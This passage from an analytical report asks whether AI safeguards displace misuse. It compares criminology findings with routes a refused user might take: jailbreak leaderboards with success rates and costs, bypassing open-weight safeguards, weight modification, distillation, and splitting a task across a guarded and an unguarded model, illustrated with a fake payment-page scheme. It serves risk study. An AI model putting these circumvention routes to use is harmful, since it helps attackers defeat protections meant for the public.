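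Two older reviews give a similar picture. John Eck found in 1993 that only three of 33 studies reported substantial displacement. René Hesseling found in 1994 that 40 per cent of 55 studies reported none, but this is less reassuring than the guide suggests, because it implies that most reported at least some.

The studies behind such reviews are often small. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) looked at research on "hot spots" policing, which concentrates patrols on the streets with the most crime. The median study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some looked for displaced crime only within a block or two. Blattman and colleagues think the combined evidence is compatible with both large displacement and large diffusion.

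### London after the 2005 bombings

After suicide bombers attacked London's transport system on 7 July 2005, police moved officers into the centre of the city, raising deployment there by over 30 per cent for six weeks. Draca, Machin and Witt (2011), in *Panic on the streets of London*, used this increase to estimate how police numbers affect ordinary crime. That effect is usually hard to measure because cities send more police to places where crime is rising, but this increase was a response to terrorism.

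Crime fell in central London compared with outer London. Draca and colleagues estimate that 10 per cent more policing reduces crime by 3 to 4 per cent, so 30 per cent more would reduce it by roughly 9 to 12 per cent. Blattman and colleagues cite the study as finding no evidence that crime moved elsewhere.

That finding also matters for the main estimate. Suppose central London and the outer boroughs each had 100 crimes, and 10 moved from the centre to the outer boroughs. The centre would then have 90 and the outer boroughs 110, so the centre would look much safer by comparison even though the total had not changed.

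The bombings may also have kept people away from the centre, which would have left thieves with fewer victims. Draca and colleagues examined the timing and size of the fall partly to address this kind of objection. Six weeks is also a short time for thieves to learn a new area, and some may have waited for the extra police to leave.

### A randomised trial in Bogotá

In 2016 Blattman and colleagues worked with the city of Bogotá on a much larger test. They selected 1,919 street segments (stretches between two intersections) with moderate to high crime and randomly assigned them to more police patrols, better city services, both, or neither. For eight months, 756 segments got about 77 minutes of patrols a day on top of the usual 92. The city assigned 201 segments to better services, such as street lighting and rubbish collection. In total, 882 segments were assigned to one or both.

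Random assignment means the treated and untreated streets should have been alike in other ways. It also meant that some streets happened to be near a treated one and others did not, which let the researchers estimate how much crime moved. They counted crimes reported to the police:

| Streets | Number | Change per street | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With extra patrols | 756 | −0.098 | −74 |
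| With better services | 201 | −0.133 | −27 |
| Within 250 metres of extra patrols | 52,095 | +0.017 | +872 |
| Within 250 metres of better services | 21,286 | +0.002 | +42 |
| Net change | | | +813 |

Taken literally, the estimates imply that the measures prevented 101 crimes and added 914 nearby, a displacement ratio of 9. It is hard to see how preventing one theft could cause nine others, so much of this is probably chance. The estimated increase near extra patrols is only one crime per 59 streets in eight months, but the total is large because it covers 52,095 streets. The 95 per cent interval for the net change runs from 914 fewer crimes to 1,926 more. When Blattman and colleagues instead counted how many treated streets were nearby, the estimated effect on neighbouring streets changed from an increase in crime to a decrease.

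They put more weight on the finding that citywide crime did not fall by more than 2 to 3 per cent. But a fall that large was hardly possible unless the benefits also spread to untreated streets. Untreated streets in the trial averaged 0.743 reported crimes, so the 882 treated streets would have had about 655 without the measures, out of roughly 40,000 in the city. Even if the measures had stopped all of those crimes and none had moved, the city's total would have fallen by only about 1.6 per cent. The trial is good evidence against the large diffusion of benefits that earlier research had led the city to expect, but it can't be used to determine whether all of the prevented crime moved or none of it did.

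Across the treated and nearby streets combined, property crime rose by an estimated 990 offences and violent crime fell by an estimated 177. Neither change is statistically significant by itself, but chance alone would produce a gap this large between them only about 7 per cent of the time. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief still wants money on the next street, whereas someone who avoids a fight may no longer want to fight an hour later.

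Two studies found displacement among offenders with strong reasons to carry on. In Mexico, drug traffickers moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, and in India, drunk drivers took other roads to avoid police checkpoints.

The London and Bogotá results may be compatible. London had more police across whole boroughs, so a thief had to travel some distance to avoid them, while in Bogotá an unprotected street was usually nearby.

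### Protection that thieves cannot see

All these measures let offenders see which places to avoid, but nothing on the outside of a car shows whether it has LoJack, a radio transmitter that helps police find the car if it is stolen. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied what happened to car theft in US cities where drivers could buy LoJack.

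Suppose 5 per cent of the cars in a city have a hidden transmitter and a professional thief steals 20 cars a year. If stickers identified the protected cars, he would steal 20 of the others, for a displacement ratio of 1. Without stickers, the chance that at least one of his 20 cars has a transmitter is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Choosing different cars doesn't lower this risk, so he can reduce it only by stealing fewer. Someone who steals a single car for a joyride runs a 5 per cent risk. Hidden protection therefore most affects professional thieves, who are otherwise the most likely to find a way around an obstacle.

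Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack was available, while other crime did not change appreciably. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles after the device arrived. Other things will have contributed, but the falls are very large for a device that few drivers owned.

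Car owners received less than a tenth of the benefit of the hidden transmitter, because it made thieves warier of every car in the city. Drivers therefore buy too little hidden protection, whereas each owner of the two identical towers had reason to buy too much visible protection.

As with Bier's air marshals, the protection works best if thieves know that some cars have it but not which ones.

### Taking down DDoS-for-hire sites

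The criminal market most like the market for AI models is the one for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, where many websites sell nearly the same service. In a DDoS attack, many computers flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites called "booters" sell these attacks by subscription, starting at a few dollars a month. Customers need almost no technical skill, and many are teenagers who want to knock opponents out of an online game.

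Police have repeatedly shut down booters, which are websites that sell DDoS attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found that attack traffic fell only temporarily after the FBI seized 15 of these sites in December 2018. One site soon reopened at a new address.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a bigger operation. In December 2022, police seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those operating. In May 2023 they seized another 11, nine of which had reopened after the first wave. The researchers hosted the notice that replaced the seized sites, so they could see who was still trying to visit.

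| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Reopened | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to reopen | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on number of attacks | Fell by 20–40% for up to six weeks | None clearly detectable |

The reopened sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the originals, although most had almost the same name. But the number of attacks returned to its earlier level within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over some of the business, or that customers moved to other services or other kinds of attack. The two largest booters, which by their own figures carried out more than half of all attacks, survived both waves.

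Another possibility is that most of the lost visitors had never launched many attacks. Vu and colleagues think a smaller and more committed group of users remained after the first wave. If a few heavy users account for most attacks, a takedown can drive away most customers without reducing the number of attacks much.

These results are difficult to turn into a displacement ratio. Some attacks came from reopened booters, which means the hardening failed, not that attackers switched. The initial fall is also uncertain, because DDoS attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four datasets show a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no takedown. But in all four, the fall in 2022 did not last.

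Records of visits to seized sites give some idea of how easily customers could switch. Of about 653,000 internet addresses that visited a seized site, a quarter visited at least two such sites. One person can have several addresses and several people can share one, so this is only a rough guide to the number of users. The records also leave out visits to booters that were still open, so more users may have known of an alternative.

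Britain's National Crime Agency tried to make switching riskier by setting up fake booters. The agency told people who registered that the site belonged to the police and that DDoS attacks are illegal. As with LoJack, customers could not tell which option was safe. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest dropped after roughly a week. One user of a hacking forum advised others to avoid such sites entirely. Vu and colleagues could not separate the effect of the fakes from that of the seizures.

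The agency had earlier tried to reduce demand. For six months from December 2017, it paid for Google advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but its apparent effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

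Booter operators, like their customers, have been persistent. The US Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown* announced the arrest of four administrators in Poland, several of whom had run sites that US authorities had already seized. Even so, *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the research by Vu and colleagues, argues that turning booters from casual tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals would be a win.

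### When dark-web markets close

Dark-web markets are websites where people trade drugs, stolen cards and other illegal goods, usually for Bitcoin. Bitcoin transactions are public, so researchers can sometimes follow the same customer from one market to another. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) tracked customers this way for 24 markets that closed between 2011 and 2019. Police had raided nine of them. Administrators had closed three voluntarily and shut the other twelve to steal their users' money.

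After a closure, total trade across all markets recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three. Five days after a closure, the number of regular users (those who had traded within the previous week) trading on another market was 85 per cent of what ElBahrawy and colleagues would have expected without the closure. About 38 per cent of all users in the data made only one transaction, so the share of all customers who moved must be much lower.

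The users who moved were also the heavier traders, with a median trade of about $3,900, compared with $390 for those who did not move. This helps explain how total trade could recover even though many people left.

When a market closed, an average of 66 per cent of the users who moved in the first week chose the same new market, usually the one with the most trade. They had little need to search because news sites and search engines listed the markets that were still open. Users behaved similarly whether the police or a dishonest administrator had closed the old market.

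### What makes displacement more likely

Four conditions explain much of the difference between these cases. The table adds examples from Guerette's guide. The shoplifter and the under-age drinkers are hypothetical.

| Condition | Offenders tend to switch | Offenders tend to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Close substitutes | Another booter sells the same attack | Cheque fraud fell in Sweden after new identity checks, with no sign of a move to other crimes |
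| Low search cost | Public lists show which dark-web markets are open | Under-age drinkers do not know which other shops would serve them |
| Professional offenders | Heavy traders find a new market within days | A casual shoplifter does not travel to a distant supermarket |
| Strong, lasting motive | Traffickers in Mexico move to the next municipality | A brawl that police prevent may never happen |

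Most of the evidence for these conditions compares different crimes in different places, so other differences could explain the results. The best evidence comes from comparisons within a single study, such as property and violent crime in Bogotá or heavy and light traders on the dark web. Even in these comparisons, the conditions overlap. Someone who trades every week has more money at stake than an occasional buyer and probably knows more markets too.

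One condition can also favor displacement while another discourages it. A teenager who wants to disrupt an online game has close substitutes and can find them easily, but may not care enough to look. According to Guerette's guide, even motivated offenders need time to learn a new place or method, so crime falls at least for a while. That delay was about six weeks for DDoS attacks and a few days for dark-web trade.

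How quickly booters reopened is weak evidence about AI safeguards. Booter operators wanted their customers back and bought new web addresses to reach them, whereas an AI company that refuses a dangerous request isn't looking for another way to fulfil it. The behaviour of booter customers is a better guide to what a refused user might do.

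## How easily can a refused user find another AI model?

When police seized a booter, its customers could often find another site that sold the same attack. Someone whom an AI model refuses also has at least five alternatives, besides working without AI. The table gives a rough idea of what each requires, but the entries for skill and delay are mostly judgement because hardly anyone has measured them.

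| Route | Money | Skill | Delay | Lost capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's hosted model | A subscription, plus the cost of getting past any safeguards | Low if the model complies, otherwise higher | Minutes to days | Often little |
| An older or smaller model from the same company | Usually less than the newest model | Low if the model complies | Minutes | Months of progress, or more |
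| An open-weight model | Often less than a hosted model | Low through a hosting service, higher on one's own machines | Minutes to days | About three months of progress overall, probably more in cyber |
| Stolen or resold access to the same model | Whatever the seller asks | Some criminal contacts | Time to find a seller | None, but most safeguards still apply |
| Several models together | The combined cost of using each | Higher, because someone has to divide up the work | Longer | Depends on how much the guarded model will answer |

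A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts.

### Another company's model

A refused user's simplest option is to try the same request on another company's model. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published a comparison of flagship models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains how the comparison worked.

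The researchers assembled 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They also collected 67 techniques for getting past safeguards, mostly from public sources. Of the more than 100 million possible combinations of these techniques, they tried 1,000 at random and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per field, then tried the more successful ones on 24 more, and tested the survivors on all 72. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it got usable help with at least 75 per cent of the requests in a field.

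| Model | Found in 1,000 random combinations | Found in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

About one in 16 random combinations worked on Grok, and about one in 56 worked on Gemini. An attacker needs only one that works, and can then use it for most requests in that field until the company fixes the problem. A cost of $278 would deter few people planning a serious attack.

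These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues say the figures are more useful for ranking models than as actual prices. An attacker who has to build similar tools would pay more, while one who copies a working method from a forum might pay nothing.

The safeguards could still be breakable despite the two zeros. A true success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, or some 300,000 of the 100 million combinations, could plausibly produce no successes in 1,000 random tries. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which take more resources but can work better against well-protected models. The automated graders missed about 24 per cent of the successes that human reviewers found and wrongly counted only about 2 per cent of failures as successes, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

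Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help someone carry out an attack. They also tested only conversations, not agents that can use a computer by themselves. The results therefore show how easily a refused user could get an answer from another company's model, but not how useful that answer would be.

Newer models have since replaced some of these. In November 2026 results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 44 per cent on the first model and 13 per cent on the second. Gray Swan's percentages and FAR.AI's counts measure different things,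 so comparing them cannot show whether Google's safeguards improved between July and November.

Public rankings also make it easier to find the weakest model, much as lists of dark-web markets still operating helped customers who had lost their usual one. FAR.AI withheld the details of what worked but named the models, presumably because it judged that pressure on their developers would do more good than the information would do harm. Determined attackers could probably have found the weak models themselves.

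### Older models and other people's accounts

A user can also stay with the same company and choose an older or smaller model. In FAR.AI's tests, switching to the previous Anthropic or OpenAI model would not have helped much, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. With Grok, it depended on the field. Ten of the tester's chosen combinations worked for biology on Grok 4.3 and none did on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four fields.

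The differences between one company's models used to be larger. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) asked several models 50 harmful biology questions without trying to get around any safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 1.3 per cent correctly, mainly because it refused most of the rest. The company's earlier and smaller o3-mini answered 78 per cent correctly. A user refused by GPT-5 could have got most of the answers from o3-mini without any special skill.

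A company can close this route by updating or withdrawing its older models, although that inconveniences customers whose products depend on them.

Stolen or resold access gives an attacker the same model under someone else's name. This gets around an account ban, but requests from a stolen account normally go through the same filters and get the same refusals. Accounts with special privileges are an exception. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to organisations it trusted to use it for defence. A login stolen from one of them would have given an attacker a model unavailable to the public.

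### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model has no account to ban, and its developer cannot see what users ask it. Switching to one puts an attacker at a disadvantage only if it is less capable than the hosted model. Researchers usually measure this difference as a lag, the time since a hosted model first matched the open-weight model's score.

Raschka (2026) calculated the lag of open-weight models from a general index of AI ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Epoch AI, a research institute, used its own index. The main estimates for cyber ability are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, which Epoch published in October 2026.

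| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days | Raschka |
| Overall, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best from the US | 177 days | Raschka |
| Overall, January to May 2026 | The best available at each time | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
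| Attacks on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber tasks in general | GLM-5.3, released in August 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

The lag was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and it will grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed from 6–10 months in most of 2025, but warned that open-weight models might not match the large jump that hosted models made in April 2026. A joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), soon partly supported this warning. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested whether Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, which is the most serious outcome, while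 the best hosted models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

Then in August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could four months earlier. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other tests also suggest that GLM-5.3 is dangerous. For *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. With about $1,000 of computing time, it worked out the flaws and built an attack that could read files on the computer of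 anyone who opened a particular web page.

The evidence on biology is thinner. An evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An earlier comparison found an even smaller difference. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best hosted model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. But the best models all scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the test may have been too easy to separate them, in which case the 1.2-point gap would mean little.

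### What a lag costs an attacker

If open-weight models are six months behind hosted ones, the lag delays a refused user only when the attack needs an ability that hosted models first reached within the past six months. If hosted models reached the ability a year ago, the user can switch to an open-weight model today. If they reached it last month, the user has to wait about five months for an open-weight model that has it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes a related distinction between a lag in release dates, the time an actor needs to find a substitute, and an actual attack.

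Defenders who get the best hosted models first can find and fix flaws before open-weight models catch up, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. Once an open-weight model is released, nobody can take it back. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers a significant barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can keep and share it.

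Cost is unlikely to stop a refused user from switching models. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese open-weight models. The real costs may differ, because AISI used advertised prices but did not run the open-weight models through the companies that advertise those prices. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, puts the best open model's price at 60 per cent of the leading closed model's in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

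Skill is more of an obstacle for someone who wants complete privacy. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that running a large model on one's own machines takes expensive hardware and some expertise. Companies also run open-weight models for customers at low prices, but they can keep records and refuse service, so a cautious attacker has to choose between convenience and privacy.

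### Do safeguards on open-weight models survive?

Developers often train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, so a user who switches may meet another refusal, though usually one that is easier to overcome. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every field tested. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same methods all failed against Anthropic's own guarded models.

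In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused no tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI also tested the model and called its safeguards mixed, but agreed that they allowed help with building cyber exploits. The two organisations probably used different tasks. A security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that people in Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easy the safeguards were to get around.

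All of these tests used the models more or less as released, but anyone who has a model's weights can also modify them. AISI says that doing so often makes it easy to reverse refusal training, and that monitoring, filters and bans do not work once a model runs on someone else's computer.

Researchers have tried to build protection that survives such changes. One approach, called unlearning, aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, and describes leaving dangerous material out of the training data as more robust. An attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge rather than recover it, and finding good training material on weapons is much harder than switching off a refusal. Leaving material out would be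 less useful against cyberattacks, since a hacker needs much of the same knowledge as a good programmer.

### How distillation creates substitutes

Developers of less protected models can partly copy a stronger, protected one through distillation. They send the stronger model many questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. The questions can be innocent, such as ordinary programming problems. Training on the answers makes the weaker model better at programming, which is also useful for hacking.

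Distillation does not copy the safeguards around the stronger model, because filters, monitoring and account bans are separate systems on its developer's computers. Even the tendency to refuse carries over only if the new model's training includes examples of refusals.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

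Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. None of the three was neutral, and a developer could also have caught up through its own research.

If distillation matters a great deal, safeguards on the original model may also weaken its copies. A model that refuses to write exploits provides no examples of exploits to learn from. This could explain why Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind overall when its weights came out but did badly at exploiting browser flaws. The Decoder also suggests that distillation may explain the model's weak cyber results. Criminologists would call this diffusion of benefits, because a safeguard on one model would have made another less dangerous. But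 Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, may have put less effort into cyber tasks. GLM-5.3's results a month later show that any such protection either does not last long or does not apply to every developer.

### Several models together

In the routes described so far, an attacker switches from one model to another. An attacker can also use a guarded model and an unguarded one for different parts of the same task, a strategy Brown and colleagues credit to a 2024 paper by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt. The guarded model is more capable but refuses harmful requests, so the attacker gives it the difficult parts that look innocent. The harmful part goes to the unguarded model, which complies but isn't capable enough to do the whole task.

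Suppose a fraudster wants a convincing copy of a company's payment page. A guarded model may refuse to imitate the company but will build a professional payment page for an unnamed shop. A weaker model can then add the company's name and write a misleading email. The fraudster gets help from the guarded model without sending it a harmful request.

Brown and colleagues tested how much this helps. They measured uplift against the weak model working alone, so they needed questions that it could not answer by itself. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and removed those that the weak models could answer, those that guarded models did not refuse, and those on which several strong models disagreed. This left the 50 biology questions described earlier. The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, did about as well on them as someone guessing.

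The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. "Best jailbreak" is the most successful of four ways to get the guarded model to answer the harmful question itself, and "Combination" is the better of two versions of the strategy.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 19 | 51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 47 | 46 |
| o3 | 31 | 57 | 69 |
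| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 89 | 82 |

The combination helped most with GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, an attacker did slightly better by using a jailbreak than by using the combination. So hardening a model against jailbreaks may displace attackers to combinations, which give them less than a jailbreak would have but much more than a refusal.

The rise from 1 to 51 per cent overstates the benefit, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. If each question has four options, an attacker could guess after each refusal and get about 25 per cent. The uplift on GPT-5 would then be about 26 percentage points. With 50 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 7 points. Picking the right option on a test is also much easier than carrying out a biological attack. The models in the table are now at least a year old.

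Today's open-weight models are far better than Qwen2.5-7B, so an attacker needs a guarded model for fewer parts of a task, and the open-weight model is probably better at using the guarded model's answers. Brown and colleagues found similar uplift when they replaced Qwen2.5-7B with stronger open-weight models.

When an attacker combines a guarded model with an unguarded one, the two are complements, because each makes the other more useful. A company whose model refuses someone might therefore keep that person as a customer, and its logs would show a refusal followed by ordinary questions. The company could refuse those questions too, but it would then also be refusing the students, programmers and scientists who ask them.

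Brown and colleagues suggest looking at a user's whole history instead of judging each message separately, and their first tests were promising. A series of innocent questions may look suspicious together, just as ten fertiliser purchases under different names might. But this works only if the company can tell that the questions come from the same person. An attacker can spread them over several accounts or companies so that no company can link more than a few.

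## How much does an attacker lose by working without AI?

Even if every AI model refused every harmful request, attackers would still have search engines, manuals and accomplices, and they could choose a simpler weapon. Safeguards can only take away what AI adds to these, so refusing to help someone protects nobody if that person could do just as well with a library book.

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who use AI with people who work without it. Anthropic argues that the right comparison is the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. That comparison is reasonable for someone working alone. A group that can recruit a trained scientist has a better alternative than a search engine, so it loses less when models refuse.

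### People with and without AI

Three studies published in 2026 made this comparison. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) used biology problems that people can solve at a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, for the UK's AI Security Institute) tested hacking.

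| | Laboratory | Biology at a computer | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices | 157 people, from novices to technical users |
| Time allowed | 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours a task | Eight hours |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI | No AI |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models of mid-2025 | Much the same | Models of 2025, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 |
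| Result | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | About 17% of answers correct with AI, 5% without | On the easiest attack, AI added 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical users |
| Uncertainty | Ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Mostly not statistically significant |

The laboratory and hacking trials randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. Zhang and colleagues did this only for the 47 participants who worked on coding problems. The other ten alternated between the two conditions.

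### Novices in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues' participants were mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. They worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The laboratory provided equipment and materials but no instructions. The AI models ran without their usual safety filters, so the trial comes close to measuring what an attacker would lose if models refused to help.

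Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it finished the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The result is compatible with AI having hindered people or helped them substantially.

Other measurements suggest AI helped a little. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory,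 *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also found no significant difference, but it had only ten participants.

Both groups in the larger trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. But neither group could ask another person for help, even on a forum, so the trial cannot show how AI compares with an experienced accomplice.

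One explanation for the low success rates is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. The original success rate of 21 per cent, or 12 of the 56, had looked like a failure of hands-on skill. Among the 29, the rate was 41 per cent.

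The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial might well find more uplift. It is hard to predict from the notebooks how much more, because most of the people who had a workable plan still failed.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest way to misuse biology takes only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The trial supports them on growing cells, which more than half the participants managed even without AI. It supports them less on the whole sequence, which over 90 per cent of each group failed to finish, even in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

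### Novices at a computer

AI made much more difference to work done entirely on a computer. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy was about 17 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it, a ratio of roughly 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that both took, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

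In one of the eight sets of problems, people without AI scored 58 per cent and people with it scored 53 per cent. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that the set was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search. If so, a novice who already has the right manual may lose little by working without AI. However, some models refused to help with this set, which would also have reduced the benefit of AI.

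### Novice hackers

In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, hardly anyone completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices with AI did 18 points better on the easiest attack, but the groups were small. If half the participants were novices, there were about 39 in each group, and chance alone could easily move the difference by 22 points in either direction. Half the people with AI also lost time to refusals, so a model without safeguards might have helped more.

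Newer models have surpassed these results. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking.

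This study had no human participants, but the earlier trial did, and it shows how well people do on the same challenges without AI. On the harder attacks, a novice would almost certainly succeed with an agent and almost certainly fail without one. No one was defending the targets, so the difference would probably be smaller against a real company.

A novice may be able to hire someone else to carry out the attack. For a few dollars, a booter, or DDoS-for-hire service, will knock a website offline. The trial compared people who had to carry out an attack themselves, so it overstates the loss from working without AI for those who can hire someone.

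Uplift estimates go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months, and the models in the laboratory trial are now at least 15 months old. Uplift doesn't rise at the same rate as model performance, but a null result from 2025 is weak evidence of how much uplift the models of late 2026 provide.

### What experts lose

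An expert already knows much of what a model would explain, so refusals presumably slow experts down more than they limit what experts can do. The evidence for this comes mainly from small exercises run by Anthropic.

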